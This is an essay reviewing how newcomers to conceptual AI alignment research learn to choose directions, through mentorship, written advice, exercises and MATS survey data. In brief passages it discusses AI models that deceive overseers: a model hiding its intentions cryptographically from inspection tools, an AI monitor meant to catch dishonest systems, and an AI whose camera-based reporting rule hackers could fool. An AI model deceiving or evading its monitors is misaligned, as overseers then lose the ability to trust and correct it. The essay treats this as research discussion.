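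The statistician Radford Neal raised a difficulty for teaching. When a senior researcher tells a newcomer that an idea won't work because of some problem, the field may need somebody to notice that the objection is wrong, but a newcomer who gets used to accepting such verdicts is unlikely to do it. Neal thought people find it easier to question an objection in a paper than one from a mentor in conversation. If so, writing has an advantage over the personal contact that Collins's physicists relied on, at least for objections that may be mistaken. Wentworth replied that he gave his own students very little feedback on their ideas for this reason, and preferred them to practise finding holes with their peers.

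### Objections nobody has thought of

Neal and Pope were concerned with stated objections that may be invalid. Objections that nobody has raised are harder to deal with, as a commenter on Carlsmith's essay about automating alignment research pointed out. Suppose someone asks an AI whether an argument lacks anything important. The person can usually check whether a gap the AI names is real, but if the AI replies that the argument looks good, they can't check that nothing is missing. The commenter had seen language models sometimes fail to mention a serious confusion in work they were asked to assess.

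Carlsmith replied that, as long as the AI was not deliberately holding back, this was much like getting good suggestions from AI in other fields, such as a better design for a neural network. The comparison seems fair for judging how useful an AI is as a researcher, but it works less well for safety, because a developer who misses one valid objection to an alignment method may deploy a dangerous AI. If the developer misses the best network design, they can still use the second best.

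The same asymmetry affects human researchers. In Christiano's procedure, one good failure story is enough to reject a method, but repeatedly failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. A commenter on *My research methodology* noticed that Christiano was looking for a method for which nobody can think of a failure story, which is a weaker requirement than a method for which no failure story exists. Christiano said he did not expect a proof of safety. At best, he hoped for persuasive arguments, several years in which researchers looked for a failure story and found none, and experiments that might reveal what the theorists had missed.

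Wei Dai, who wrote a widely used cryptography library, asked why the history of cryptography had not made Christiano more pessimistic. Cryptographers also try to anticipate every attack, and people have broken systems with security proofs. Christiano suspected that theorists could have described most of those attacks beforehand, and that few people had cared enough to look. He said he might become more pessimistic if he went through cases where experts' analyses had failed in subtle and surprising ways.

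A long search is more reassuring when the searchers think differently from each other. Statisticians can sometimes estimate what a search has missed from the overlap between two independent attempts. If one reviewer finds 20 objections, another finds 15, and 10 are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. They have found 25 between them, so about five are probably missing. But if both reviewers learned from the same examples, the second might find only objections that the first had already found. The estimated total would then be 20 × 15 ÷ 15 = 20, and nothing would seem to be missing.

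The contest suggests how easily a list of objections can be incomplete. The judges thought 32 proposals survived every counterexample the Center had published. The Center then described new counterexamples to all the main families those proposals belonged to.

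## Writing down how to choose promising directions

Christiano's procedure helps a researcher who already has a proposal to attack, but it helps less with choosing what to work on. Other people can check a failure story, but a researcher who picks one direction over another may never learn how the neglected one would have turned out. Several experienced researchers have still written advice on this choice, mostly habits to practise and questions that readers must answer for themselves.

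### Learning taste from examples

In 2025 Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, published a series of essays that begins with *How I Think About My Research Process*. The third is about research taste, by which he means the judgment behind every open-ended decision in a project, including which problem to choose, which odd result deserves a second look and which finding to build the paper around. Nanda thinks talent helps but that people mostly learn taste, which some researchers treat as a mysterious gift.

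Nanda divides taste into four parts. Intuition is the quick feeling that an idea is exciting or a dead end. A conceptual framework is the knowledge of the field that lets a researcher explain such a feeling or overrule it. The strategic picture covers which problems matter and what other people have already tried. Conviction keeps someone going through setbacks, but Nanda warns that people usually acquire it long before their intuitions justify it. He often mentors people who start out too attached to flawed ideas, and finds that watching a few of those ideas fail helps them a lot.

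Nanda compares intuition to a neural network, which performs badly at first and improves by adjusting to examples. For a researcher, an example is a decision followed by its result. An interpretability researcher may find out within days whether an experiment was well designed, but only after months whether the project was worth doing. Someone who designs two experiments a week and chooses two projects a year gets about fifty times as much practice at designing experiments as at choosing projects. He therefore tells beginners not to worry if they are slow to learn to choose problems, and to rely on a mentor in the meantime.

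His remedy is to find more examples and learn more from each. Before asking a mentor whether to run experiment A or B, the student predicts the answer and the reasons for it. If the prediction is wrong, the student finds out what the mentor knew, repeats the reasoning in their own words and asks what is missing. Students can also practise on published papers by guessing the methods and results before reading on, though journals favour successes and many papers are flawed. They can write down what they expect from their own projects and later compare it with what happened.

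Nanda wrote for interpretability researchers and hoped the series would help in any empirical science with short feedback loops, "and possibly even beyond that." Conceptual alignment is far from being such a science. Its researchers still need a framework and a strategic picture, and a student can still practice predicting a mentor's answers. But comparing predictions with results mostly doesn't apply, and neither does Nanda's remedy for overconfidence, since few conceptual ideas visibly fail. A student of conceptual work usually can't run an experiment to find out whether the mentor was wrong, as an interpretability student sometimes can, so learning to predict the mentor perfectly means learning the mentor's mistakes too.

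### Olah's exercises

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher and co-founder of Anthropic, had tackled the same shortage of feedback four years earlier. In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), he pointed out that researchers can properly test only a few ideas a year, and suggested five ways to get faster but less reliable feedback:

1. Write down research ideas, ask a respected mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and discuss the disagreements.
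2. Watch what happens when other people try ideas you have had.
3. Ask researchers why they work on their problems and how they see the field.
4. Read the history of science to see why some people pursued important directions that their contemporaries ignored.
5. Ask how your own taste and your community's have been wrong in recent years, and make the best case for a rival school.

Suppose a student tries the first exercise on the question of how people could supervise an AI whose work they can't check. The student starts from debate between two AIs and scores four ideas before the mentor does. The ideas and scores are invented for this example.

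| Idea | Student's score | Mentor's score |
|---|---|---|
| Prove that honesty wins if both debaters argue perfectly | 8 | 3 |
| Work out when ordinary training would produce honest debaters | 4 | 8 |
| Replace the two debaters with a panel of five that votes | 7 | 2 |
| Collect false arguments that take too long to refute | 5 | 7 |

The student's ranking is almost the reverse of the mentor's. The mentor explains that five panel members trained in the same way may share the same fault, so their agreement proves little. The student can check this reason and reuse it on other proposals. The mentor thinks that theorists already know a good deal about perfect debaters and that training is the doubtful step. The student replies that a proof could show what the training should aim for, and the mentor raises the score from 3 to 5.

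In one afternoon the student has found two large mistakes, or at least two large disagreements. Another mentor, who expects companies to align AI by trial and error, might give all four ideas a 2. The student therefore learns very little from the scores alone and gets most of the benefit from the discussion.

The second exercise works less well in conceptual research. If another group proves the theorem about perfect debaters, the student learns that it was provable, but not whether it brought anyone closer to a safe AI. History has the advantage that readers know how things turned out, though knowing the outcome also makes the right choice look more obvious than it was at the time.

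Olah also described three common mistakes in choosing a problem. Some people stick with a problem they started on by chance. He suggests that every year or two they spend a week or two listing alternatives, then ask what they would choose if they were starting again. Others try to find the perfect problem before they know the area, and would do better to help with someone else's project first. PhD students may change their interests to suit a supervisor, which produces compromises instead of good ideas.

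Some researchers who responded to Olah thought mentors were part of the problem. Christian Szegedy, who works on machine learning, said that most of his research errors came from listening to criticism by mentors he respected. Sergey Gorbunov advised junior researchers not to listen to established ones, and admitted that this advice could be used against itself. Olah saw a lot of truth in Szegedy's comment but warned of survivorship bias, since people who ignored their mentors and failed are less likely to be giving advice.

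### Xu's account of theoretical work

Mark Xu's *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* (2022) tries to explain what researchers do besides proposing solutions and finding counterexamples. Xu noted that neither Christiano's essay nor the report on eliciting latent knowledge, which Xu wrote with Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, explained much about this. He thinks theorists work much as experimenters do, rather than sitting in a room waiting for a brilliant insight, as many people imagine. The difference is that theorists test their hypotheses on thought experiments and small calculations.

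He describes four kinds of work:

1. Decide what should happen in realistic cases.
2. Turn that into requirements for cases simple enough to work out by hand.
3. Find a general algorithm that meets the requirements.
4. Look for a case in which the algorithm does something unwanted.

Researchers move back and forth between these, and Xu would start to worry if he spent more than about three days on only one of them. For each, he lists questions to ask, such as whether the case could be more specific or whether two simple models of the same situation give the same answer.

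One of his examples simplifies the diamond in the vault. Two cameras watch it, and each shows a diamond if the diamond is there (*d*) or if somebody has hacked that camera (*h*₁ for the first, *h*₂ for the second). The AI knows whether *d*, *h*₁ and *h*₂ are true, and people want it to report *d*. The table compares two other rules that it might learn.

| Situation | Is the diamond there? | Rule 1: "both cameras show it" | Rule 2: "it is there and nobody hacked a camera" |
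|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond there, no hacking | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond there, one or both cameras hacked | Yes | Yes | No |
| Diamond gone, at most one camera hacked | No | No | No |
| Diamond gone, both cameras hacked | No | Yes | No |

Xu rejects the rule that relies on the cameras because a thief can fool it by hacking both. The stricter rule's only errors are false alarms, and he leaves open whether it would be acceptable. He then supposes that a single hack, *h*, affects both cameras, so the formula for each is "*d* or *h*". Swapping *d* and *h* leaves the formulas unchanged, so no method that looks only at them can tell the diamond from the hack. Real diamonds and real hacks do differ, so the researcher next asks what the simple model leaves out.

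A newcomer can work through this and get a definite answer at most steps, which makes it unusually good practice for conceptual work. But Xu gives no comparable examples of finding a general algorithm or breaking it, which he says would need too much context. Judgment probably matters most at those steps. His advice on finding the algorithm is to think about the cases until intuition handles all of them, then work out what rule the intuition is following. That may be possible for some problems, but probably not when people can use an intuition without being able to state its rules, as native speakers do with grammar. Xu also says most of his material came from extensive conversations with Christiano, which readers of the post haven't had.

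One reader had written a thesis on whether machine guns helped insurgents more than the armies fighting them. They complained that Xu seemed to be telling people to think about a problem until they could test it by ordinary methods, but no such test existed for their question. Another reader replied that the advice applied mainly to mathematical theory. If so, it covers only part of conceptual alignment, which also includes questions more like the one about machine guns, such as whether a failure seen in today's models will recur in much stronger ones.

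Another reader objected to two of Xu's general tips, that unguided exploration is seldom useful and that researchers should be able to point to concrete progress within days or weeks. The reader's counterexample was Charles Darwin, who spent five years on the *Beagle* without a fixed theoretical goal. Darwin later took about a year to get from noticing how breeders select animals to realising that selection also happens in nature. This is a fair objection to a general rule, but Darwin is an exceptional case, and many people must have explored for years and found nothing. Xu had also presented his approach as one way of doing one kind of research.

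### Advice to rely less on advice

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen doubts that newcomers can learn what they most need by reading. "You cannot read the understanding that you need," he writes in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, posted on 22 November 2025. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broadly human abilities. After about a decade on the core problems of aligning it, he thinks nobody is close to knowing how to solve them and that the field hasn't even stated them well. He recommends some of Yudkowsky's writing and little else.

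He wants beginners to play builder/breaker five or ten times as much as they otherwise would. He suggests they break about five proposals, do something else for a while, then invent one or two of their own and break those along with others from the literature. He recommends working on complete proposals for a safe and useful AI, because people who study only components won't learn about what he calls shell games. He presumably means proposals that deal with each part by assuming another part handles the difficulty. For instance, a developer might rely on an AI monitor to catch dishonest systems, but need a way of catching dishonesty to train the monitor.

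Benson-Tilsen suggests generalising boldly from each failure, perhaps to a claim that no proposal can work unless it does X, and then looking for counterexamples. He accepts that many of these claims will be wrong. One that survived the search would be very helpful for choosing directions, since it would rule out a whole class of proposals.

Much of Benson-Tilsen's advice conflicts with Xu's and Nanda's. Xu says to go to great lengths, though not to any length, to avoid work that seems like philosophy, and expects concrete progress within weeks. Benson-Tilsen wants people to question what truth and goodness are, and to stay with fundamental questions for as long as it takes. Nanda thinks beginners should lean heavily on mentors and established directions, whereas Benson-Tilsen wants them to defer as little as possible. A newcomer who reads all three already needs research judgment to decide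 whom to follow.

Benson-Tilsen suggests that mentors with very motivated students give advice that is firm but as abstract as possible. He compares this to a climbing coach who tells a climber to try a wider variety of moves instead of saying where to put a foot. The climber gets useful help but still has to find the route. He adds that good advice should pass through "the chronophone".

### Archimedes's chronophone

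The chronophone comes from *Archimedes's Chronophone*, a thought experiment that Yudkowsky published in 2007. Archimedes has invented a telephone through time, and a person today can use it to give him advice. However, it transmits the way of thinking that led the caller to the advice instead of the caller's words. If the caller recommends votes for women, Archimedes hears that Syracuse should install a tyrant of great personal virtue, because the caller was repeating what their own culture regards as good government and Archimedes hears his culture's equivalent.

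Careful arguments don't help if the caller started with the conclusion and looked for reasons to support it, because Archimedes then hears an equally careful argument that wealthy male landowners deserve special privileges. But a caller who has really questioned whether modern scientific method is correct could prompt Archimedes to question what his own contemporaries took for granted.

Benson-Tilsen uses the idea to test what a mentor is teaching. A mentor who tells a student to defer to a particular expert on an important question is passing on a general policy of deferring to somebody. In 2016, two students with that policy could have reached opposite views on whether AI first needed a theory of intelligence, only because their mentors admired different experts.

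The test is harder to apply than it looks. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that there is no single way to translate ideas from one age to another. Mentors have a similar problem, since "Read Christiano on this" could mean deferring to someone famous or finding whoever has argued the point in most detail. People can also apply general advice lazily. Benson-Tilsen warns that people who set out to question assumptions often pick the easiest one, such as what "alignment" means, and use it to avoid hearing what experienced researchers have learned.

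Yudkowsky wrote a follow-up because a surprising number of readers had missed his lesson and listed things they would like to tell Archimedes. One suggested decimal notation. Yudkowsky explained that this would come out as the number system Syracuse already used, and that a better equivalent today might be a programming language that makes computing easier for beginners.

### Why people agree with advice and don't use it

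Raemon, a member of LessWrong's staff, tried to explain such failures in *Subskills of "Listening to Wisdom"* (2024). He describes a graduate student who hears "pace yourself, or you'll burn out", takes burnout to mean being a bit tired for a week, and carries on until they burn out. He also describes a start-up founder who hears that many talented people have failed to solve some problem, concludes that those people didn't really try, and a year later publishes a post explaining that the problem is hard.

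Both understood the words and neither disagreed with them. Raemon thinks such advice fails because listeners need to change their minds far more than they expect, and keep feeling that they already have. The belief they need to change may also support their idea of who they are, which makes it painful to give up. Someone new to alignment may agree that most proposals fail and still expect their own to succeed.

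In Collins's mismatched salience, the expert leaves out something the learner needed to hear, whereas Raemon's student was told but didn't grasp how much it mattered. Numbers might help learners grasp this. Collins wanted scientists to report how many attempts a result had taken. A researcher who wrote that 40 of their last 45 ideas had failed would be harder to misunderstand than one who wrote that research is difficult. Raemon wondered whether appreciating such magnitudes might be a separate skill, but hadn't found a reliable way to teach it.

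He lists about fifteen skills that the two people need between them. For instance, the adviser should be able to describe what someone who had really absorbed the advice would do differently. The listener has to keep working after they first feel they have understood, and can also ask how someone might wrongly believe they had got the point.

Raemon tried this out in a two-hour conversation with George Wang, who had told him he would learn something important by practising a competitive game. Wang described, among other things, how chess players can see from their ratings that hundreds of hours of work may bring only a small gain. They finished without working out what Raemon would do differently, so he added some guesses afterwards. He says he has never achieved a complete transfer of this kind, only a few partial ones.

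The commenter PoignardAzur was not persuaded. They compared the theory to a plan for reaching the Moon with Aristotle's physics, and were annoyed that Raemon had guessed at a lesson the conversation hadn't reached. They thought people learn by trying and failing, and Raemon still hadn't practised chess. Raemon agreed that he should look harder for ways to prove his theory wrong. If PoignardAzur is right, learning is harder in conceptual alignment, where people rarely see their ideas fail.

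### Yudkowsky's complaint

Yudkowsky had been writing about reasoning and AI for two decades when he published *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect that AI would kill everyone. Towards the end he complained that nobody else had written such a list. He could not explain his ability to notice fatal difficulties without someone arguing him into seeing them, and wrote, "I do not know how to train it into others."

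He said that reading the list would not make anyone a core alignment researcher, because a core researcher has to be able to write it from scratch, unprompted. He expected some of his analysis to be mistaken, and thought that finding and fixing the mistakes would require the same ability. He had tried very hard to replace himself before his health got worse, and believed he had failed.

Evan Hubinger called this a ridiculously unfair criticism. He said that anyone who writes an overview of AI safety selects different points, and that many of Yudkowsky's points answered particular bad plans that nobody else had reason to discuss. Hubinger matched nearly all of the 36 technical points to earlier work by himself, Christiano, Richard Ngo or Scott Garrabrant, and set aside a few as replies to specific bad plans. He then picked three at random and quoted the earlier passages. Another commenter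 largely accepted two of these matches but thought the third missed Yudkowsky's point.

Others defended the complaint. One said the earlier work didn't explain as clearly or frankly why the situation looked so bad. Another took Yudkowsky to mean that nobody was discovering new difficulties, and suspected that Yudkowsky's own ideas had prompted some of the work Hubinger cited. Yudkowsky challenged Hubinger to name difficulties the list had left out. Hubinger offered several. One was that even perfect tools for inspecting a finished model could not prove it safe without access to its training process, because a deceptive model might have hidden its intentions cryptographically. Yudkowsky urged him to write up more of them, though he thought his own list had concentrated on more central problems.

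This exchange undermines the claim that nobody else could write such a list. It also shows how hard the complaint is to settle, since the two men would have to agree on which difficulties are central. Writing the list unprompted is also a poor test of ability, because a researcher with excellent judgment could choose to write something else, and after June 2022 nobody who had read the list could take the test.

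Yudkowsky also softened his claim to have started from nothing. He acknowledged that several people, including the roboticist Hans Moravec and the novelist Vernor Vinge, had told him that this was important to look at. They had therefore influenced his choice of subject, even if they didn't persuade him of the difficulties he later found.

### Whether reading changed anyone's choices

There is no good evidence that any of these texts has improved its readers' choice of research directions. No published study has compared readers with non-readers, or compared how people rank directions before and after reading. Olah thought his exercises had helped him and "the occasional person I mentored or managed", but he called the post a rough note that he might not stand by. Benson-Tilsen says he has mentored a number of people "with unknown success".

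Readers' reports are more enthusiastic but no easier to interpret. Several thanked Xu for a helpful post but didn't say what they did differently afterward. One reader said that, of all the LessWrong posts they read in 2024, Raemon's helped their daily life the most. They added that they couldn't fully apply it until they learned, during a master's degree in education, to consider how advanced a learner was.

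One LessWrong reader does describe a definite change of mind about how to do research, but it went against the written advice. In *Part 2* of a self-described rant about the site's research culture, they argue that telling people to tackle the hardest part first discourages them from learning from easier versions of a problem. They came to this view by watching alignment researchers rely heavily on earlier results and improve on them gradually.

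## Learning from a single mentor

In 2021, John Wentworth tried to train a newcomer. Someone had asked what he would do with more funding, and his main answer was to take on an apprentice. *The Apprentice Experiment* (2021) describes three beliefs about training that he wanted to test.

He thinks that problems nobody understands resemble each other, even when they come from different fields. If specialist knowledge were enough, specialists could already make progress on these problems. Researchers therefore depend more on general skills, such as finding structure in a subject that nobody has mapped.

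He also thinks that employers can't easily hire people who already have many of these skills. Suppose one applicant in ten has any given skill, and having one skill doesn't make an applicant more likely to have another. An employer would then have to see about 100 applicants to find one with two particular skills, and about 100,000 to find one with five. But teaching five skills should take at most about five times as long as teaching one, provided that learning one doesn't make another harder to learn. This argument works only if people can teach the skills, which was the point in doubt.

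He calls a skill illegible when it is so ingrained that the expert no longer notices it. His remaining belief was that an apprentice would learn such skills by watching, trying things out and getting feedback, ideally every day.

Wentworth had planned to advertise, screen applicants lightly and pick one at random. He wanted to test whether he could produce a skilled researcher, and choosing somebody already exceptional would have undermined the test. Before he could advertise, a LessWrong member, Aysajan, publicly asked to become somebody's apprentice. Aysajan worked at a Canadian business school and had a doctorate in operations research. Wentworth thought Aysajan's CV was typical enough, but admitted that few people would make such a request in public, so the result might be hard to repeat.

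Aysajan was to spend a few months on the sort of projects Wentworth had done before he turned to alignment, which is a difficult subject to practise on. One early exercise concerned Cox's theorem, which derives the rules of probability from a few assumptions about reasoning. Aysajan looked for other systems that satisfy the same assumptions. His other tasks included reading Wikipedia's lists of unsolved problems and modelling a change in India's farm subsidies. Wentworth wanted him to choose 10 to 20 hard problems and base his projects on them.

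Wentworth set no outcome measure for the experiment. He wrote that success would be obvious if it went as well as he hoped, and that any proxy would miss what he cared about. Without a measure, he could have recognized a spectacular success but couldn't tell a modest benefit from none. With one apprentice and no comparison, he also couldn't know how much Aysajan would have learned alone.

When a reader later asked how it had gone, Wentworth replied that he didn't think the practice loop had ever properly got going. He had let Aysajan choose his own problems, and now thought he should have assigned them at first and taught problem choice later. They had also begun technical study too soon. Wentworth realised only quite late that Aysajan lacked the skill of keeping a typical concrete example in mind while working on something abstract, which Wentworth considered very important.

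This is a good example of Collins's mismatched salience. Wentworth began the apprenticeship with a theory that experts overlook their own skills, and still overlooked one of his own for much of it. He eventually found it by working with Aysajan, which he could hardly have done with someone who only read his posts.

By then, Wentworth had also worked with teams in a larger training programme. He concluded that, for the same amount of his attention, about three people working nearly full time on the same problems in one room were much more focused than people in other arrangements. The teams also differed from Aysajan in how Wentworth found them and what they worked on, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of sharing a room.

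### What only a mentor can pass on

When another reader asked Wentworth how he taught, he distinguished between what students merely get faster with a mentor and what they can get in basically no other way.

A mentor helps a student learn faster what they could also learn from a textbook or by working on a project. A textbook can warn against only the most common mistakes, but a mentor can point out the one the student is making. Wentworth recommends that the mentor then explain the general pattern behind the mistake, so the student can recognise the next case. The mentor also has to judge how long to let the student struggle before helping, so that the student neither becomes dependent nor wastes weeks.

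Wentworth thinks only a mentor can pass on the illegible skills, mainly by demonstration. The mentor tackles a problem while the student watches, and then the student tries, or the student goes first. Often neither can say what the mentor is doing differently, but he hopes the student will pick up enough to imitate it.

Learning from a mentor is easier to picture with a laser than with an argument, because a student can't watch somebody think. Even a mentor who thinks aloud may leave out the steps that have become automatic. For example, when Wentworth writes numerical code, he keeps track in his head of each array's dimensions and roughly how long each part will take to run, which someone watching him type wouldn't see. He later turned the habit into an exercise in which students predict both and then run the code to check.

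Once he had noticed the habit, he could teach it in a paragraph, so the line between his two kinds of mentoring depends partly on how well mentors understand themselves. The exercise also relies on a computer that corrects the student within seconds. A student who imitates how a mentor rejects alignment proposals gets no such correction, and may copy the mentor's manner without learning the judgment behind it.

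### Bloom's two sigmas

Wentworth expected his apprentice to benefit from what he called Bloom's two-sigma effect. In a 1984 essay, the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom claimed that individual tutoring raises students' achievement by two standard deviations, or sigmas. That would lift an average student above about 98 per cent of those taught in an ordinary class.

Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* traces Bloom's claim about tutoring to experiments by two of his doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. They randomly assigned children aged about 9 to 14 to ordinary lessons, tutoring or "mastery learning", which combined class teaching with extra tests and corrections. The children spent three weeks studying probability or map-making, topics chosen because the children knew nothing about them. The tutored children scored about two standard deviations higher than those in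 ordinary lessons.

But tutored children who fell below 80 per cent on a quiz (90 in Burke's study) also got corrections and a second quiz, which gave them about an hour more teaching a week. The mastery-learning classes had corrections and repeat quizzes but no tutors, and they beat the ordinary classes by about 1.1 standard deviations. That leaves about 0.9 for tutoring, some of which may be due to the tutors' special training. Only one of the six experiments in the two dissertations used strictly one-to-one tutoring.

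Reviews of tutoring studies have found much smaller effects than Bloom's two sigmas. Two years before his essay, Peter Cohen, James Kulik and Chen-Lin Kulik averaged the results of 65 studies and found that tutoring raised scores by 0.33 standard deviations. The gain was 0.84 on narrow tests that the researchers had written, but only 0.27 on broader standardised tests. A 2020 review of 96 randomised studies by Andre Nickow, Philip Oreopoulos and Vincent Quan found an average gain of 0.37, enough to take a student from the 50th percentile to the 64th, and no study in it reached two sigmas.

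An effect of 0.37 is still large for education, but it only weakly supports apprenticeship in research, because the students were mostly schoolchildren learning things their tutors already knew. About half of Bloom's effect came from testing the children and correcting their mistakes, but a mentor in conceptual alignment has no answer key to correct from.

### Wentworth's exercises

The teams Wentworth had worked with were part of MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, formerly ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), the largest mentorship programme in alignment. Fellows do research under a mentor for 12 weeks in Berkeley or London, and can apply to continue for another six to twelve months.

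In late 2022 Wentworth gave his MATS stream six weeks of online workshops, four days a week and usually about an hour a day. He had tried about half of the exercises on Aysajan and designed many others to fix weaknesses he had noticed while working with him. Some of the main ones were:

| Exercise | Skill |
|---|---|
| List as many alignment proposals as possible while partners look for flaws, then patch the flaws | Knowing the standard proposals, and noticing which failures keep coming back |
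| Write a program to find a neural network's goals, using an imaginary computer that finishes any calculation at once | Seeing which obstacles remain when computing power is free |
| Work out where a ball will land after it leaves a ramp, and put a cup there | Probably, getting something right on the first try |
| Read the summary of an experiment and explain how it might fail to measure what it claims to | Predicting how experiments mislead |
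| Pause after each sentence of a technical text to think of a concrete example | Following abstract arguments |
| Define an intuitive idea, such as the boundary of an agent, in mathematics, then ask what would go wrong if people relied on the definition | Choosing good definitions |
| Find the closest real-world counterpart to an alignment strategy | Using evidence that already exists |

For the last exercise, Wentworth compared debate between AIs to a jury trial. Juries often reach wrong conclusions after hearing both sides, which he took as a bad sign for debate. One participant was inclined to agree but wanted to hear the best case for debate first. That was a sensible reaction, since developers can question and retrain an AI, which jurors can't do with lawyers.

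The exercises exposed gaps that participants might not have found by reading. One participant realized on the first day that they had hardly any views on alignment they could defend without preparation. In another workshop, participants had to state a conjecture about a concept and prove it. Many wrote a definition but never claimed that anything followed from it. Wentworth blamed his instructions. He had run the workshop before with people who needed different help, and he thought he should have stressed this time that a conjecture assumes some properties and derives others from them.

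He also thought that many exercises had needed more time, and that people couldn't predict which would help them. That unpredictability is a reason to try them all, but it also makes the course hard to evaluate, because any one participant can expect several exercises not to help.

In most of the workshops, having a partner matters more than having Wentworth there. Even in the session where he commented on participants' plans, one participant thought most of the value came from his interesting passing remarks, and that people could get the same from reading his posts. These remarks sound like the "mumbled asides" that Kanigel credited with teaching young biomedical researchers, except that Wentworth had published many of his.

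### What MATS has measured

MATS surveyed its 63 scholars in the winter of 2023–24. They rated their mentorship 8.1 out of 10 on average, and 38 per cent called it the most valuable part of the programme. Half of the rest chose their fellow scholars. The median scholar's mentor spent two hours a week communicating with them, or about 20 hours over the ten-week research phase. By comparison, Checkhov and the Glasgow physicists had worked together for about 90 hours in one week.

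MATS scholars also scored their own research taste before and after the program. On the scale, 5 meant they could tell when they were stuck but not necessarily find a better direction, and 8 meant they could usually find and pursue fruitful directions independently. The average score rose by 1.35 points, compared with 1.53 for technical depth and 1.93 for knowledge of the field.

Scholars couldn't see their earlier answers, so they weren't just adding points to an old score. But a person needs some research judgment to assess their own, and several scores fell, perhaps because those scholars had learned how much they didn't know. The scale also partly measured confidence. A 3 meant that someone was not often confident about when to abandon a direction, so a scholar's score could rise because they became more confident, even if their judgment hadn't improved. MATS also had no comparison group.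 Many of these scholars would otherwise have spent the winter on independent research, work or classes, and might have improved anyway.

The survey can show that scholars felt more capable, which matters if it keeps them in the field, but not that they got better at telling good research directions from bad ones.

In the third quarter of 2025, MATS surveyed 123 of its alumni and asked how the programme had helped them. They mentioned research or technical skill most often (32 times), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from their mentor (21). The last three, which all concern reputation and contacts, together got more than twice as many mentions as skill. Responding was voluntary, and successful alumni were probably more likely to do it.

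Mentors see fellows' work directly, but their ratings are of little use for measuring research judgment in particular. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* examined ratings of domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission across four cohorts. A single factor accounted for 60 to 69 per cent of the variation, so a fellow whom a mentor rated highly on one quality usually scored well on all of them. This may be a halo effect, in which mentors who are impressed by a fellow give them higher ratings on every quality, or the best fellows may really be good at everything.

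MATS also had reviewers grade the research plans that fellows wrote during the programme. These grades should reflect judgment, because a good plan requires a good choice of direction. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* found that the grades correlated only weakly with mentors' ratings (0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three successive cohorts). The grades also had almost no relation to whether fellows later published anything.

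For summer 2026, MATS tried testing research taste directly by asking applicants to evaluate an invented research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports the results for 393 applicants to empirical projects. A randomly chosen applicant whom a mentor had shortlisted would outscore a randomly chosen applicant whom no mentor had shortlisted about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A score based on credentials predicted shortlisting about as well, and the two scores were almost unrelated, so the test apparently measured something that a CV doesn't show. But 24 applicants whom MATS flagged for misusing AI scored as well on average as the top group.

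Applicants took the test before they had a mentor, so its results don't show what mentors teach. MATS could find out more by giving a similar test at the end of the program, ideally also to applicants who narrowly missed a place.

In the wider analysis by MATS (2026), application data explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in mentors' ratings in three cohorts. A coding test predicted which applicants got in but not how mentors later rated them. These results suggest that Wentworth was right that selecting good researchers is hard, but they don't show that training them is any easier.

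Little of this evidence concerns conceptual work. In the winter of 2023–24, just over half of the scholars' final presentations involved interpretability. For summer 2026, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 126 offers among 2,203 applicants. Of these offers, 107 went to people who had expressed an interest in empirical research and 36 (about 29 per cent) to people who had expressed an interest in theory; applicants could choose both. The share of conceptual projects is probably lower than 29 per cent, since some of the people interested in theory will have joined empirical projects.

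### Who gets a mentor

Far more people want mentors than can get them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the field's hiring problems, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety fellowships this year, although many programmes accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. Most of these people are junior and will need guidance from senior researchers, who are scarce.

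In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS heard from 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders that each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls, so organisations hire people who need hardly any. Teichman called research taste perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to cultivate. Some organisations added that a three-month fellowship is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. If so, a fellow's success may reflect the mentor's judgment rather than their own, and the difference won't be clear until the fellow has to choose a problem alone.

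Willing mentors aren't always in short supply. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to mentor at MATS and asked for a total of 223 scholars, but the programme expected to take only 80. Money and confidence in the mentors both limited the intake. MATS had 12 advisers from across the field rate the prospective mentors. It accepted those who averaged at least 7 out of 10, plus some with lower ratings to keep a variety of research.

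MATS selects people through what it calls a chain of trust, in which staff choose advisers, advisers choose mentors, and mentors choose scholars. This is reasonable for a programme whose staff can't be experts in everything, but each link depends on somebody's research judgment, and MATS has no independent way to check the advisers' judgment. One reader wanted MATS to publish the advisers' names, because statistics about their backgrounds gave outsiders little reason to trust the choices.

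Mentoring also takes time away from the mentor's own research. In the winter of 2023–24, 95 per cent of MATS mentors reported that taking another scholar would slow their own projects. MATS reduced the burden by hiring research managers, who meet scholars regularly to discuss plans and obstacles. The median mentor estimated that this saved four hours over the programme. Research managers can take over much of what Wentworth thinks a mentor only speeds up, which leaves mentors more time to demonstrate research, but they can't replace a mentor who has no time to do so.

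### Learning in a PhD instead

People can get around the shortage of mentors by learning research from someone outside alignment. Some career advisers recommend ordinary academic or engineering jobs as the main way into the field, partly because these jobs depend less on the few alignment mentors. A doctoral student also has years to see projects succeed or fail, whereas a MATS fellow may finish only one. The students of future prizewinners took about a decade to overtake their peers, so whatever they learned was slow to show in their work.

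Wentworth has argued for recruiting physicists with postdoctoral experience, mainly because they know a lot of applied mathematics. He thinks people usually start making progress on the hard parts of alignment by noticing an analogy with something they already understand and borrowing its tools. He believes anyone who can stay motivated through enough textbooks can learn most of this knowledge. One reader was surprised that he valued a physics doctorate more for its technical content than for the tacit skills it teaches.

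Another participant in that discussion doubted that physics training was the main thing missing. They thought researchers on such problems need a rare willingness to stay confused, and pointed out that Einstein took about ten years to develop special relativity from his first inkling of it. Doctoral students rarely have that freedom, because they must publish and please a supervisor. Someone replied that plenty of other people may be just as obsessed, but with the wrong things.

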